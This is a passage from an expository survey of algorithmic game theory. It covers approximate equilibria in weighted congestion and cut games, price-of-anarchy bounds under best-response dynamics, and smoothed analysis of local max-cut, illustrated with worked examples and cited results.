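Some best responses to the modified delays are not best responses to the real delays, and a move may even raise the player's real cost. Players in the same phase also respond to different delays, so Rosenthal's potential for the real delays may rise. Skopalik and Vijayalakshmi therefore use the potential for the modified delays to limit the number of moves. This potential also falls when a player divides their real cost by more than $p$, because $p$ is higher than $\lambda$ and each modified delay is between one and $\lambda$ times the real delay.

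Their method works for any delays that never decrease as users are added, but the limit on the number of moves then grows with the cube of $\Delta$, the largest factor by which a resource's delay rises as its users increase from one to $n$. For polynomial delays of fixed degree $d$, $\Delta$ is at most $n^d$. The method doesn't contradict Scheder and Tantow's result, because the exponential delays in their hard games make $\Delta$ exponentially large.

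### Players of different weight

So far, all users of a resource have added equally to its delay. In a *weighted congestion game*, players can have different weights, just as a lorry takes up more of a road than a car. A resource's delay depends on the total weight of its users, and a player's cost is their weight times the total delay they experience.

Such games may have no exact potential. Rosenthal's potential works because players who arrive one by one and pay the delays on arrival always pay the same total, whatever their order. Suppose two players with weights 1 and 2 arrive at a resource, and $x$ is the total weight on it:

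| Delay | Weight 1 arrives first | Weight 2 arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 + 6 = 7 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| $x^2$ | 1 + 18 = 19 | 8 + 9 = 17 |
| Substitute for $x^2$ | 2 + 28 = 30 | 16 + 14 = 30 |

With linear delays, both orders give the same total, so every weighted game has a potential. The totals differ when delays are quadratic, and some of these games have no pure Nash equilibrium. Deciding whether a given weighted game has one is NP-hard.

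The substitute in the last row comes from *Approximate Pure Nash Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games* (Caragiannis, Fanelli and colleagues, 2018). Multiplying out $(w_1 + w_2)^2$ gives $w_1^2 + 2w_1w_2 + w_2^2$. The substitute sets every coefficient to 2, which gives $2w_1^2 + 2w_1w_2 + 2w_2^2$. For weights 1 and 2, the delay rises from 9 to 14. In general, every term in the substitute for $x^k$ has the coefficient $k!$. With these delays, the sum of the payments no longer depends on the order of arrival, so the substitute game has an exact potential and therefore a pure Nash equilibrium.

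The original coefficients are all between 1 and $k!$, so for delays of degree $d$, each player's substitute cost is between 1 and $d!$ times their real cost. In an equilibrium of the substitute game, a player's real cost is at most their substitute cost, which is at most the substitute cost of switching to any other strategy, which is at most $d!$ times the real cost of switching. So every weighted game with delays of degree $d$ has a $d!$-approximate equilibrium. The factor is 2 for quadratic delays and 6 for cubic ones.

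Caragiannis and colleagues compute an approximate equilibrium by playing the substitute game in phases. Their algorithm sorts players by their current costs, so a player may move in many phases before freezing. It can't use lone costs because a player of weight one million can multiply a light player's delay by far more than $n^d$. The algorithm can start from any state, and the number of moves is polynomial in the length of the game's description.

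For linear delays, the guarantee is slightly above $(3+\sqrt5)/2$, or about 2.62, compared with 2 when all weights are equal. For polynomial delays of degree $d$, it is $d^{2d+o(d)}$, where $o(d)$ is a term that grows more slowly than $d$.

A best response in the substitute game can make a player worse off in the real one. Suppose a player of weight 1 is alone on a road with delay $3.5x^2$, and another player of weight 1 is alone on a road with delay $x^2$. If the first player joins the second, the first player's substitute cost falls from 7 to 6, but their real cost rises from 3.5 to 4. Caragiannis and colleagues also give a version in which players make only real best responses, but its guarantee is much weaker, at $d^{O(d^2)}$.

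Giannakopoulos, Noarov and Schulz (2018), in *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Weighted Congestion Games via Best-Responses*, improved this to $d^{d+o(d)}$ with real best responses from any starting state. They keep the original delays and use an approximate potential, which replaces each term $x^k$ in a delay with

$$x^{k+1} + \frac{k+1}{2}\,x^k.$$

When a player joins a resource, this function rises by at least the player's cost there and at most $d+1$ times that cost. So it always falls when a player cuts their cost by a factor of more than $d+1$. The algorithm therefore requires even players in the lower cost range to cut their cost by a factor slightly above $d+1$, rather than just above 1.

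The newer guarantee grows more slowly with the degree than the earlier one, but with the constants in the two papers, it is better only from degree 9 upward. For quadratic delays, Giannakopoulos and colleagues set $p$ to 10,752, while the bounds in the earlier analysis give a factor of about 216. At lower degrees, the advantage of the newer approach is that players never have to make a move that raises their real cost.

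Giannakopoulos and colleagues also describe an earlier randomised algorithm by Feldotto and others, which reaches a $d^{d+o(d)}$-approximate equilibrium with high probability. It divides the total cost of a resource among its users by the Shapley value, a rule based on how much each user adds to the cost, averaged over all orders of arrival. These shares are hard to compute exactly, so the algorithm estimates them from random samples. Its running time grows with the number of strategies, which can be exponential in the size of a road network.

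Much better approximate equilibria exist than these algorithms are guaranteed to find. Giannakopoulos and colleagues cite a proof that every weighted game with delays of degree $d$ has a $d$-approximate equilibrium. For quadratic delays this factor is 2, while the earlier analysis guarantees a factor of 216 in polynomial time. They also cite games with no approximate equilibrium within a factor of order $\sqrt d$.

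### When the scales are not far apart

Phases are necessary because costs can differ by exponentially large factors. When costs can't differ that much, simpler rules are enough. Ren, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *ρ/(1-ε)-approximate pure Nash equilibria algorithms for weighted congestion games and their runtimes*, assume that all weights are between 1 and $W$, and that the largest coefficient in the delays is at most $A$ times the smallest positive one. They let players make best responses without sorting the players into blocks or freezing any of them.

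Their better method guarantees a factor of $\rho/(1-\varepsilon)$, where

$$\rho = \frac{2W(d+1)}{2W+d+1}.$$

This is always less than $d+1$. For quadratic delays and weights of up to 10, it is about 2.6. At each step, the method considers only players who can divide their cost by more than $\rho/(1-\varepsilon)$. It chooses the one whose current cost minus $\rho$ times their new cost is largest, because an approximate potential is guaranteed to fall by at least that difference.

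If the players have different strategies and there are $n$ players and $m$ resources, the number of moves is at most of the order of

$$\frac{m\,A\,(d+1)\,n^{d+1}\,W^{d+1}}{\varepsilon}\,\log(n\,c_{\max}),$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost any player can have. The proof compares the mover with the player who has the highest cost, as Chien and Sinclair do. Players can't copy the mover here, but the assumptions ensure that no player's cost is more than a certain factor above anyone else's. That factor contains $A$, $W$ and $m$.

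The limit is polynomial only as long as $A$ and $W$ are small. If we make the largest coefficient ten times larger, which adds only one digit to the game's description, the limit also becomes about ten times higher. The result therefore doesn't cover games with exponentially different scales, for which the algorithms with phases still work. When all players have the same strategies, Ren and colleagues obtain a limit without $A$ or $m$:

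$$\frac{n\,(1+W)^{d+1}}{\varepsilon}\,\log(n\,c_{\max}).$$

This extends Chien and Sinclair's result to players of different weights, though with the larger factor $\rho/(1-\varepsilon)$.

### Cut games

The guarantee for linear delays doesn't cover cut games, whose edges correspond to delays of $wx - w$. Because of the negative constant, an edge causes no delay until both its ends use the same resource. A player's lone cost is therefore zero, whatever their later costs are.

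*Approximating Pure Nash Equilibrium in Cut, Party Affiliation, and Satisfiability Games* (Bhalgat, Chakraborty and Khanna, 2010) nevertheless gives a polynomial-time algorithm that computes a $(3+\varepsilon)$-approximate equilibrium for any $\varepsilon > 0$. The algorithm also works for party affiliation games, in which some edges join friends. At a 3-approximate equilibrium, at most three quarters of each player's edge weight is unsatisfied.

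Their algorithm doesn't just let players make large enough improving moves in the original game, as Chien and Sinclair's does. Bhalgat and colleagues show that this approach can't yield a $(1+\varepsilon)$-approximate equilibrium in time polynomial in both the size of the game and $1/\varepsilon$. Small thresholds stop play early in Michel and Scott's slow game, but they therefore can't work this well in all cut and party affiliation games.

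*Short sequences of improvement moves lead to approximate equilibria* (2014) extends the positive result to a broader class of games, in which players choose values to satisfy weighted constraints. From any starting state in these games, a polynomially long sequence of improving moves leads to an approximate equilibrium, and the paper gives an algorithm that finds one. This is compatible with Michel and Scott's example. The only sequence of improving moves to an exact equilibrium there is exponentially long, but play can pass through an approximate equilibrium early on.

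In 2022, Caragiannis and Jiang lowered the factor for cut games from 3 to 2.7371. At an equilibrium with this factor, at most about 73.2 per cent of the weight of any player's edges is uncut. Their method also proceeds in phases, but adds a step in which several players switch sides together.

Players can sometimes gain by switching together when none can gain by switching alone. For example, in a ring of four players with edges of weight 1 and two adjacent players on each side of the cut, nobody gains by switching alone. But if two neighbours on opposite sides both switch, all four edges are cut and everyone's payoff rises from 1 to 2.

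Checking every group of players for such a switch would take exponential time. Caragiannis and Jiang instead use a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that represents players by vectors and computers can solve efficiently. If its value is negative, no group of the players under consideration can improve considerably by switching together. Otherwise, the algorithm uses the vectors and random choices to find a group that can.

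## Does total cost become low before any equilibrium is reached?

The algorithms for asymmetric games need someone to decide who moves when. Without that, play can take exponentially many steps to reach even an approximate equilibrium. But whoever runs a road network may care more about drivers' total travel time than about whether they have stopped switching routes. The *social cost*, the sum of all players' costs, can become fairly low long before play settles.

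### The price of anarchy

Even at an exact equilibrium, the social cost can be above the minimum. The *price of anarchy* is the social cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible social cost. In the earlier game with three players and six resources, for example, each player has a cost of 5 if all take the long option and 2 if all take the short one. Both states are equilibria, with social costs of 15 and 6, and 6 is the lowest possible social cost. The price of anarchy is therefore 2.5.

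No game with linear delays and non-negative coefficients has a higher price of anarchy. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) gives a short proof, which is easiest to follow when each delay equals the number of users. Let $C(S)$ be the social cost of an equilibrium $S$, and $S^*$ the state with the lowest social cost. Suppose a resource has $k$ users in $S$ and $k^*$ in $S^*$.

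1. No player can gain by switching alone to their strategy in $S^*$. A player who did so would find at most $k+1$ users on each resource, so $C(S)$ is at most the sum of $k^*(k+1)$ over all resources.
2. For whole numbers, $k^*(k+1) \le \tfrac53 (k^*)^2 + \tfrac13 k^2$.
3. The sum of $k^2$ over all resources is $C(S)$, and the sum of $(k^*)^2$ is $C(S^*)$. So $C(S) \le \tfrac53 C(S^*) + \tfrac13 C(S)$, which gives $C(S) \le \tfrac52 C(S^*)$.

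The same argument covers approximate equilibria. If no player can reduce their cost by more than a factor of $\alpha$, the right-hand side in step 3 grows by a factor of $\alpha$. For any $\alpha$ below 3, the social cost is then at most $5\alpha/(3-\alpha)$ times the lowest possible. This bound is about 2.9 for $\alpha = 1.1$ and 10 for $\alpha = 2$.

An approximate equilibrium of such a game therefore has a fairly low social cost. But a state with a low social cost may not be an approximate equilibrium, because a player whose own cost is very low may still be able to cut most of it.

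### A high social cost means that someone can save a lot

We can also apply the proof to a state that isn't an equilibrium. Let $\Delta$ be the sum of what each player could save by moving alone, with everyone else staying put. Step 1 then holds once we subtract $\Delta$ from the social cost, and the result is

$$C(S) \le \tfrac52\, C(S^*) + \tfrac32\, \Delta.$$

If the social cost is five times the lowest possible, for instance, $\Delta$ is at least a third of the social cost. At least one of the $n$ players can then save at least $1/(3n)$ of the social cost by moving. The potential is never higher than the social cost, so this move lowers the potential by at least a fraction $1/(3n)$.

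The potential can't keep falling this quickly for long. Suppose 100 players start from a potential a million times its minimum, and the player with the largest absolute saving always moves next. Within about 22,800 moves, play must reach a social cost of at most 2.75 times the lowest possible. Unlike Chien and Sinclair's theorem, this argument doesn't require players to have the same strategies available, because it doesn't rely on one player copying another's move. It also doesn't require players with small costs to settle. They can keep play going for exponentially many steps, but they contribute little to the total.

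### When anyone may move next

Under other orders of play, the player with the largest saving may have to wait, and other players' moves may remove that saving in the meantime. Awerbuch and colleagues showed in 2008 that this does little harm if resources have bounded jumps, players move only when they save more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of their cost, and every player gets a turn at least once in every $T$ steps.

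Among the players who can save more than a fraction $4\varepsilon$ of their cost, let $j$ be one who can save the most, and let $s$ be that saving. Let $A$ be the sum of the costs of the players who move before $j$'s turn, each taken just before that player moves. A mover who leaves resources that $j$ uses lowers $j$'s cost by at most the mover's old cost. A mover who joins resources that $j$ wants to use raises the delay on those resources by at most $\gamma$ times the mover's new cost, where $\gamma$ is the bound on jumps.

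- If $A$ is at most $s/(4\gamma)$, these changes are too small to matter much, and $j$ can still save at least $s/2$ when their turn comes.
- If $A$ is larger, the movers themselves have lowered the potential by more than $\varepsilon A$, because each saved more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of their cost.

In both cases, the potential falls by at least $\varepsilon s/(4\gamma)$ within $T$ steps. The number of steps needed is at most of the order of

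$$\frac{\gamma n}{\varepsilon\delta}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{\Phi_{\text{start}}}{\Phi_{\min}}\right) T,$$

where $\delta$, which must be at least $4\varepsilon$, sets how close the social cost gets to the price of anarchy times the lowest possible. For 100 players with linear delays who take turns in a fixed order and ignore savings below 1 per cent, the proof guarantees a social cost below three times the lowest possible within about 2.8 billion turns, again starting from a potential a million times its minimum. The limit is generous, but it is polynomial.

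With linear delays, the ratio of total cost to the lowest possible total cost approaches 2.5, or about 2.618 if players also have different weights. With polynomial delays of degree $d$, the ratio it approaches grows roughly like $d^d$. In cut games and market sharing games, where players maximise payoffs, total payoff reaches nearly half the best possible, provided that players who move choose their best response.

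### Play can leave a good state again

A move that helps one player can raise the social cost. Suppose two drivers choose between a road whose delay equals its number of users and a road with a fixed delay of 2.5. With one driver on each, the social cost is 1 + 2.5 = 3.5. If the driver on the fixed-delay road switches, that driver's delay falls by 0.5, to 2, but the other driver's delay rises from 1 to 2. The social cost therefore rises to 4, even though the potential falls from 3.5 to 3.

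With linear delays, the social cost can at most double after play reaches a good state, because it is always between one and two times the potential, and the potential never rises. For polynomial delays of degree $d$, the factor is of order $d$ instead of 2. Awerbuch and colleagues add that their limit on the number of steps covers the total spent in states above the target cost, however often play reaches the target and leaves it again. In cut games, the social cost never rises, because each edge counts for both its ends and the social cost is therefore exactly twice the potential.

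### Plain best responses can keep the cost high

The threshold is necessary for this result. Without it, players with large costs could remove $j$'s opportunity by making moves that save them almost nothing, and the potential would hardly fall. Awerbuch and colleagues construct a game with linear delays in which this happens for exponentially many steps. Every player regularly gets a turn and plays a best response, yet at the end of these steps the social cost is still of order $\sqrt n/\log n$ times the lowest possible.

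Most of the cost falls on players who form a binary counter. Each of them has an alternative resource that would have a much lower delay if nobody else used it. But a group of about $\sqrt n$ other players moves from one of these resources to the next, and the whole group is on a counter player's alternative whenever that player gets a turn. The counter player therefore doesn't switch, and the group moves on. Additional players slightly change the delays in between, so that each of the group's moves is a best response.

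The crowd has to move many times while each counter player moves only once. Plain best responses might therefore do better if no player could move much more often than any other.

### One turn each

Christodoulou, Mirrokni and Sidiropoulos show in *Convergence and Approximation in Potential Games* that, with linear delays, the social cost after a round in which each player makes one best response is at most of order $n$ times the lowest possible, whatever the starting state.

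In some games it is that high in any order of play. Suppose there are two groups of 50 players, and every delay equals the number of users. Each player can use a resource shared with their own group, a private resource, or all 50 private resources of the other group. Everyone starts with the third option, so every private resource has 50 users. The first players to move choose their group's shared resource, where their delays are 1, 2, 3 and so on. A private resource becomes attractive only once the two shared resources have 50 users between them, and those players alone then add at least $25^2 + 25^2 = 1{,}250$ to the social cost. If everyone used their own private resource, the social cost would be 100. A second round would remove most of the excess cost, because the private resources are no longer crowded.

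The social cost after one round depends on the starting state. If players enter an empty game one at a time, each choosing the best strategy on arrival, the cost is at most about 4.24 times the lowest possible, or about 7.46 times if players have different weights.

In cut games, one round in a random order gives a cut with an expected weight of at least an eighth of the maximum. If players ignore gains below a fixed percentage, one round in any order reaches a constant fraction of the maximum. But Christodoulou and colleagues also found exponentially long sequences of plain best responses in which everyone regularly gets a turn and the cut remains poor. These sequences require large edge weights. When all edges have weight 1, a number of rounds proportional to $n$ is always enough to reach a constant fraction of the maximum, and some graphs need at least on the order of $\sqrt n$ rounds.

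### Many rounds with fair turns

The bound on total cost improves quickly with more rounds of play. *On the Impact of Fair Best Response Dynamics* (Fanelli, Moscardelli and Skopalik, 2011) divides play into rounds of $T$ best responses in which each player moves at least once and at most $\beta$ times. With linear delays, the social cost after about $T \log\log n$ best responses is at most of order $\beta$ times the lowest possible, even if players move for small gains.

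The double logarithm appears because each round reduces the ratio of the social cost to its minimum to roughly the square root of that ratio. Suppose again that delays equal the number of users. At the start of a round, the current delays on the players' strategies in the best state $S^*$ add up to the sum of $k\,k^*$ over all resources. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most $\sqrt{C(S)\,C(S^*)}$. If the current social cost is 10,000 times the lowest possible, the sum is at most 100 times the lowest possible, and players who make best responses won't accept a total much higher than that.

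Earlier movers in the same round can crowd the resources that later movers want, and the more often they move, the more of this they can do. Fanelli and colleagues show that the crowding adds only an amount proportional to $\beta$. If $x$ is their limit on the ratio after one round, the limit after the next is

$$4\sqrt{x} + 8\beta + 2.$$

With a million players who each move once per round, the limits are:

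| Round | Social cost is at most this many times the lowest possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000,002 |
| 2 | 5,667 |
| 3 | 311 |
| 4 | 81 |
| 5 | 46 |

The limit levels off at about 33 for $\beta = 1$ and at about 127 for $\beta = 10$. These constants are far above the price of anarchy of 2.5, but the dependence on $\beta$ is nearly unavoidable. For any small $\eta > 0$, Fanelli and colleagues construct games in which the social cost stays at order $\beta^{1-\eta}$ times the minimum for exponentially many best responses. The players in these games form levels, and those on one level repeatedly block the good resources of the next level. A group that may move $\beta$ times per round can block $\beta$ other groups in turn, so a few very active players can keep many others in a bad state. In one version, about $n^{1/4}$ players make $\sqrt n$ best responses per round while everyone else makes one,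 and the social cost stays at order $n^{1/4}/\log n$ times the minimum.

Choosing the next player at random also lowers total cost quickly. Awerbuch and colleagues cite a proof by Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta that random best-response play reaches a social cost within a constant factor of the minimum in expected polynomial time.

In symmetric games, it doesn't matter how often the most active players move. A player who moves can choose any strategy in $S^*$, so their new cost is at most the average cost of switching to one of those strategies, and no group can keep blocking one player's only good option. As long as everyone moves at least once in every $T$ best responses, the ratio falls to a constant after about $T\log\log n$ best responses.

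### How much approximation changes the social cost

If play does settle at an approximate equilibrium, its social cost may differ from that of an exact one. With a few players, the comparison is awkward because exact equilibria can have different social costs, such as 6 and 15 in the game with six resources. When there are so many drivers that each has a negligible effect on traffic, all exact equilibria have the same social cost. Cheng and Jiang (2026) study this case in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* They let drivers use any route that takes at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ longer than the fastest.

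Tolerating slightly slower routes can reduce total travel time by a much larger percentage than the tolerance itself. Suppose a journey has ten stages, and in each stage drivers choose between a road whose delay equals the share of traffic on it and a road with a fixed delay of 1. At the exact equilibrium, everyone takes the variable road in every stage and the journey takes 10. Now suppose a different tenth of the drivers takes the fixed road in each stage. Each variable road then carries nine tenths of the traffic, so every journey takes 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1. The fastest route takes 9, so each driver's route is only about 1 per cent slower than the fastest, yet every journey takes 9 per cent less time than at the exact equilibrium.

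The detours thin out the traffic on the original routes, which lowers the total delay there by 10 per cent, and they add back only 1 per cent, the square of a tenth. With linear delays, the share added back is always at least the square of the share saved. The drivers' tolerance limits the share added back to about $\varepsilon$, so the share saved can be as large as about $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

For polynomial delays of degree $d$ and small $\varepsilon$, Cheng and Jiang prove that the social cost can be lower or higher than at an exact equilibrium by a fraction of about $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$, and that some games reach these limits. Their exact formulas for linear delays give:

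| Extra time drivers tolerate | Largest possible reduction in social cost | Largest possible increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 8.6% | 11.0% |
| 10% | 19.7% | 43.2% |

The price of anarchy alone gives weaker limits on how much total cost can change. It is 4/3 when delays are linear and each driver is a negligible share of the traffic, so even with a tiny tolerance it would allow total cost to fall by up to 25 per cent or rise by up to 33 per cent.

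How much the social cost can change also depends on the network's layout. In a series-parallel network, built from single roads by repeatedly joining networks end to end or side by side, the social cost can rise by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ and fall by about $h\varepsilon$, where $h$ is the number of roads on the longest route. In networks with cross-links between routes, the larger changes of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ can occur even if no route has more than three roads. If delays can rise arbitrarily steeply, some networks have approximate equilibria whose social cost is almost zero compared with the exact equilibrium's, however small the tolerance.

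## Are the long paths typical, or do small changes remove them?

Programs that search for good cuts by switching one vertex at a time rarely follow exponentially long paths. *Local max-cut in smoothed polynomial time* (Angel, Bubeck and colleagues, 2016) cites Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis, who wrote in 1988 that nearly all the empirical evidence supported this.

The slow games also depend on exact weights. In Michel and Scott's cut game, the third player in each row has two edges of equal weight, so an edge of weight 1 to the level below decides when this player moves. With 84 players, a millionth of the heaviest weight is about 17,000. If we change every weight by a random amount up to that size, one of the two equal edges almost certainly becomes heavier than the other by far more than 1. If the edge to the second player is heavier, the third player no longer has to wait for the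 level below. If the other edge is heavier, the third player doesn't move, and play along the row stops there.

### Random noise on every weight

Smoothed analysis makes this idea precise. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice. For a cut game, it works as follows:

1. An adversary chooses the graph and, for each edge, a probability distribution for its weight between −1 and 1. No distribution may have a density above $\phi$ anywhere.
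2. Chance then draws each weight independently from its distribution.
3. We ask how many moves play can take, either on average or with high probability over the random weights.

For example, the adversary can choose any interval of width $1/\phi$ and have a weight drawn uniformly from it. With $\phi = 1/2$, every weight is uniform over the whole range. As $\phi$ grows, the noise shrinks and the model approaches the worst case. To keep the ties in the 84-player game accurate to within one unit, the adversary would need a $\phi$ of more than $10^{10}$, so a limit proportional to $\phi$ doesn't contradict the slow examples.

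The limits below for play with one mover at a time cover every starting state and every order of moves.

### Players with few neighbours

The simplest case is a graph in which each of the $n$ players has at most $\log_2 n$ neighbours. Here, even the smallest possible gain is unlikely to be tiny.

- When a player switches, the gain is the sum of the player's edge weights, each with a plus or minus sign. For given signs, fix all the weights except one. The gain can lie between 0 and $\varepsilon$ only if the last weight falls in an interval of length $\varepsilon$, which has probability at most $\phi\varepsilon$.
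- A player with $d$ neighbours has at most $2^d$ patterns of signs. The probability that any player in any state has an improving move worth at most $\varepsilon$ is therefore at most $n 2^d \phi\varepsilon$.
- Since $2^d \le n$, setting $\varepsilon = 1/(\phi n^3)$ makes this probability at most $1/n$. The potential can fall by at most $n^2/2$ in total, so play almost always ends within $\phi n^5/2$ moves.

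Elsässer and Tscheuschner proved the first polynomial bound for such graphs, assuming Gaussian noise. Giannakopoulos, Grosz and Melissourgos, in *On the Smoothed Complexity of Combinatorial Local Search*, allow any noise with bounded density. They show that the expected number of moves is at most of order $\phi\, 2^d n m^2$, where $m$ is the number of edges.

With 1,000 players and 10 neighbours each, there are about a million patterns to rule out. If every player neighbours every other, there are more than $10^{300}$ patterns, and the argument no longer gives a useful limit.

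### Long runs of tiny gains

In a dense graph, some moves may well gain almost nothing, but Michael Etscheid and Heiko Röglin showed that a long run of such moves is unlikely. This gave the first good bound for all graphs. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2019) explain and improve the argument in *Smoothed complexity of local Max-Cut and binary Max-CSP*.

Since the potential has a limited range, extremely long play must contain $5n$ consecutive moves that each gain at most a tiny $\varepsilon$. The gains of different moves are not independent, because the same edges count in many of them. But if $r$ of the gains in a given sequence of moves are linearly independent combinations of the weights, so that none can be computed from the others, the probability that every move gains at most $\varepsilon$ is at most $(\phi\varepsilon)^r$, the same bound as for $r$ independent gains.

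The next problem is that a player's gains depend on the sides of all its neighbours, including those who never move during the run. There can be almost $2^n$ arrangements of these players, too many to rule out one by one. Etscheid and Röglin avoid this by adding a player's gains from two successive moves. Suppose $v$ starts on the same side as $a$ and $b$, with an edge of weight 0.3 to $a$ and one of weight 0.5 to $b$. By switching, $v$ gains 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. If $b$ then switches too, $v$ gains 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 by switching back. The two gains sum to 1, twice the weight of the edge to $b$. The edge to $a$ cancels because $a$ did not move.

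Now only the players who move matter. For a block of $\ell$ moves, there are at most $n^\ell$ sequences of movers and $2^\ell$ arrangements of their starting sides. Etscheid and Röglin prove that any $5n$ moves contain a block in which the number of independent sums is at least of order $\ell/\log n$. The probability that a bad block of length $\ell$ exists is then at most

$$(2n)^\ell \,(\phi\varepsilon)^{c\,\ell/\log n}$$

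for some constant $c > 0$. This becomes small once $\varepsilon$ is around $1/(\phi\, n^{O(\log n)})$, so play ends within $\phi\, n^{O(\log n)}$ moves with high probability.

Chen and colleagues lowered the limit to $\phi\, n^{O(\sqrt{\log n})}$. They construct a graph and a sequence of moves in which no block does better than Etscheid and Röglin's estimate of $\ell/\log n$, so that estimate cannot be improved. They therefore delete some moves from the block without changing the sums the proof needs. The shorter block has at least on the order of $\ell/\sqrt{\log n}$ independent sums, where $\ell$ is now the length of the shorter block.

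Both limits are *quasi-polynomial*, meaning that the exponent grows with $n$, but very slowly. For a million players, if the hidden constants were 1 and the logarithms had base 2, the factor that multiplies $\phi$ would fall from about $10^{120}$ to about $10^{27}$. By comparison, the number of states has more than 300,000 digits.

### Graphs with a polynomial bound

More is known about some kinds of graph:

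| Graph | Limit on the number of moves |
|---|---|
| Any | $\phi\, n^{O(\sqrt{\log n})}$ |
| At most order $\log n$ neighbours per player | polynomial in $n$ and $\phi$ |
| Complete, with noise on every pair | $O(\phi\, n^{7.83})$ |
| Sparse everywhere | $\phi$ times a polynomial in $n$ |

For complete graphs, Angel, Bubeck and colleagues proved the first polynomial bound on the number of moves, of order $\phi^5 n^{15.1}$. They conjectured that the true dependence on $n$ is close to linear. Bibak, Carlson and Chandrasekaran (2018) reduced the bound to order $\phi\, n^{7.83}$ in *Improving the smoothed complexity of FLIP for max cut problems*. They showed that every $2n$ moves almost certainly improve the cut by at least order $1/(\phi\, n^{4.83})$. Since the total improvement is at most $n^2$, multiplying $n$, $n^2$ and $n^{4.83}$ gives the $n^{7.83}$ in the bound. If players choose between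 three sides instead of two, the exponent in their bound rises to 99.1.

A limit for complete graphs does not directly apply to other graphs. In the model for arbitrary graphs, only existing edges receive noise. If we treated a missing edge as an edge of weight 0 in a complete graph, the noise would give it a small random weight, and players with no connection in the original game would affect each other.

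*Local Max-Cut on Sparse Graphs* (Schwartzman, 2023) proves a polynomial limit on the number of moves for graphs whose edges can be divided into a small number of forests (sets of separate trees). The number of forests may grow almost as fast as $\log n$. This includes every graph that we can draw without crossing edges, even if one player has thousands of neighbours. The proof sorts the players into layers so that each player has few neighbours in their own layer and the layers above. If a player moves twice and no neighbour in a lower layer moves in between, only the edges to the player's few other neighbours can appear in the sum of the two gains, so the sum is rarely tiny. Players can't go long without making such a pair of moves.

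Nobody has proved a polynomial bound for all graphs. Schwartzman calls this a major open problem in smoothed analysis. Michel and Scott listed it as open in September 2024, and it appears to still be open in late 2026.

### When three players may switch together

Some programs for finding large cuts move several vertices at once. Noise still helps if at most two move together. *Smoothed Complexity of SWAP in Local Graph Partitioning* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proves a quasi-polynomial upper bound on the number of steps in this case. According to Michel and Scott, the result applies to complete graphs and assumes that two vertices never move together when moving one alone would improve the cut more.

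When groups of three players can switch together, random noise in the weights does not always remove the long paths. Michel and Scott construct graphs with $n$ players in which some sequences of improving steps have length $2^{\Omega(\sqrt n)}$, meaning at least $2^{c\sqrt n}$ for some constant $c > 0$. Such sequences exist with high probability even if every weight is drawn uniformly from an interval and the starting state is random.

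The graph has $k$ pairs of hubs, with no edges between hubs. Each hub has a number of neighbours proportional to $k$, and each neighbour has two further neighbours of its own. The graph therefore has on the order of $k^2$ players.

In the first stage, neighbours of the hubs switch sides one at a time, improving the cut each time. Their sides determine the signs in the sum that gives a hub's gain. With 40 neighbours, there are about $10^{12}$ combinations of sides, and some of them bring the sum extremely close to any target value within a wide range. The switches are chosen so that the gains of successive pairs of hubs are very close to 1, 1/3, 1/9 and so on, which are the scales required for a slow game, even with the noise.

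The second stage is a binary counter. Suppose there are two pairs of hubs, and switching a hub gains 3 in the first pair and 1 in the second. Switching it back loses the same amount.

| Step | Hubs that switch | Improvement of the cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One hub of the second pair | 1 |
| 2 | The other hub of the second pair | 1 |
| 3 | One hub of the first pair, while both of the second pair switch back | 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 |
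| 4 | One hub of the second pair | 1 |

Adding a third pair of hubs with gain 9 lets these four steps happen twice. Between the two rounds, a hub of the new pair switches and resets both gain-3 hubs, for an improvement of 9 − 3 − 3 = 3. One of the gain-3 hubs then switches again and resets both gain-1 hubs. Each further pair at least doubles the number of steps.

In step 3, the hub of the first pair could have improved the cut by 3 on its own, but the group improves it by only 1. A rule that always chooses the largest improvement would avoid this sequence. Michel and Scott leave open whether play with groups of three is fast under that rule, under a random choice of steps, or in dense graphs. The example doesn't affect the limits for players who move one at a time. With groups of two, the same hubs allow only on the order of $k^2$ steps. More generally, Michel and Scott prove that any sequence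 of improving steps by one or two players has at most on the order of $n^2$ steps if no two players who move share an edge.

### Exact equilibria of congestion games

To add noise to a congestion game, we have to decide which numbers to disturb. Giannakopoulos, Grosz and Melissourgos consider three kinds of delay:

- **Arbitrary delays.** The delay for each resource and each number of users is a separate random number between 0 and 1. It need not rise with more users.
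- **Polynomial delays.** The coefficients are random and non-negative.
- **Step functions.** The delay jumps up at certain numbers of users. The adversary chooses where the jumps occur, and their sizes are random.

They obtain good limits when no player changes more than $B$ resources in a single move. For arbitrary delays, the expected number of improving moves to an exact equilibrium is at most of order

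$$\phi\, n^{B+3} k^2 m^2,$$

where $m$ is the number of resources and $k$ is the largest number of strategies that any player has. The reasoning is the same as for cut games with few neighbours. When a player changes from one given strategy to another, the gain depends only on how many users there are on at most $B$ resources. There are at most $n^B$ combinations, so the smallest possible gain is unlikely to be tiny. For step functions with at most $d$ jumps per resource, the factor $n^B$ falls to $(d+1)^B$, because the number of users matters only through the jumps it has passed.

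Games with a constant $B$ can still be hard in the worst case. In Elsässer and Tscheuschner's hard cut games, for example, $B$ is 10, since a player with five neighbours leaves five resources and joins five others. Noise makes the exponentially long paths in such games unlikely.

The limit grows with $k$, which can be exponentially large in road networks. Giannakopoulos, Grosz and Melissourgos therefore assume that only a polynomial number of each driver's routes can be best responses, and that each of these routes uses at most a constant number of roads. Under these assumptions, best-response play takes polynomial time on average. The limit on route length excludes networks like Ackermann and colleagues' grid, where routes get longer as the number of drivers grows.

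### Approximate equilibria without these restrictions

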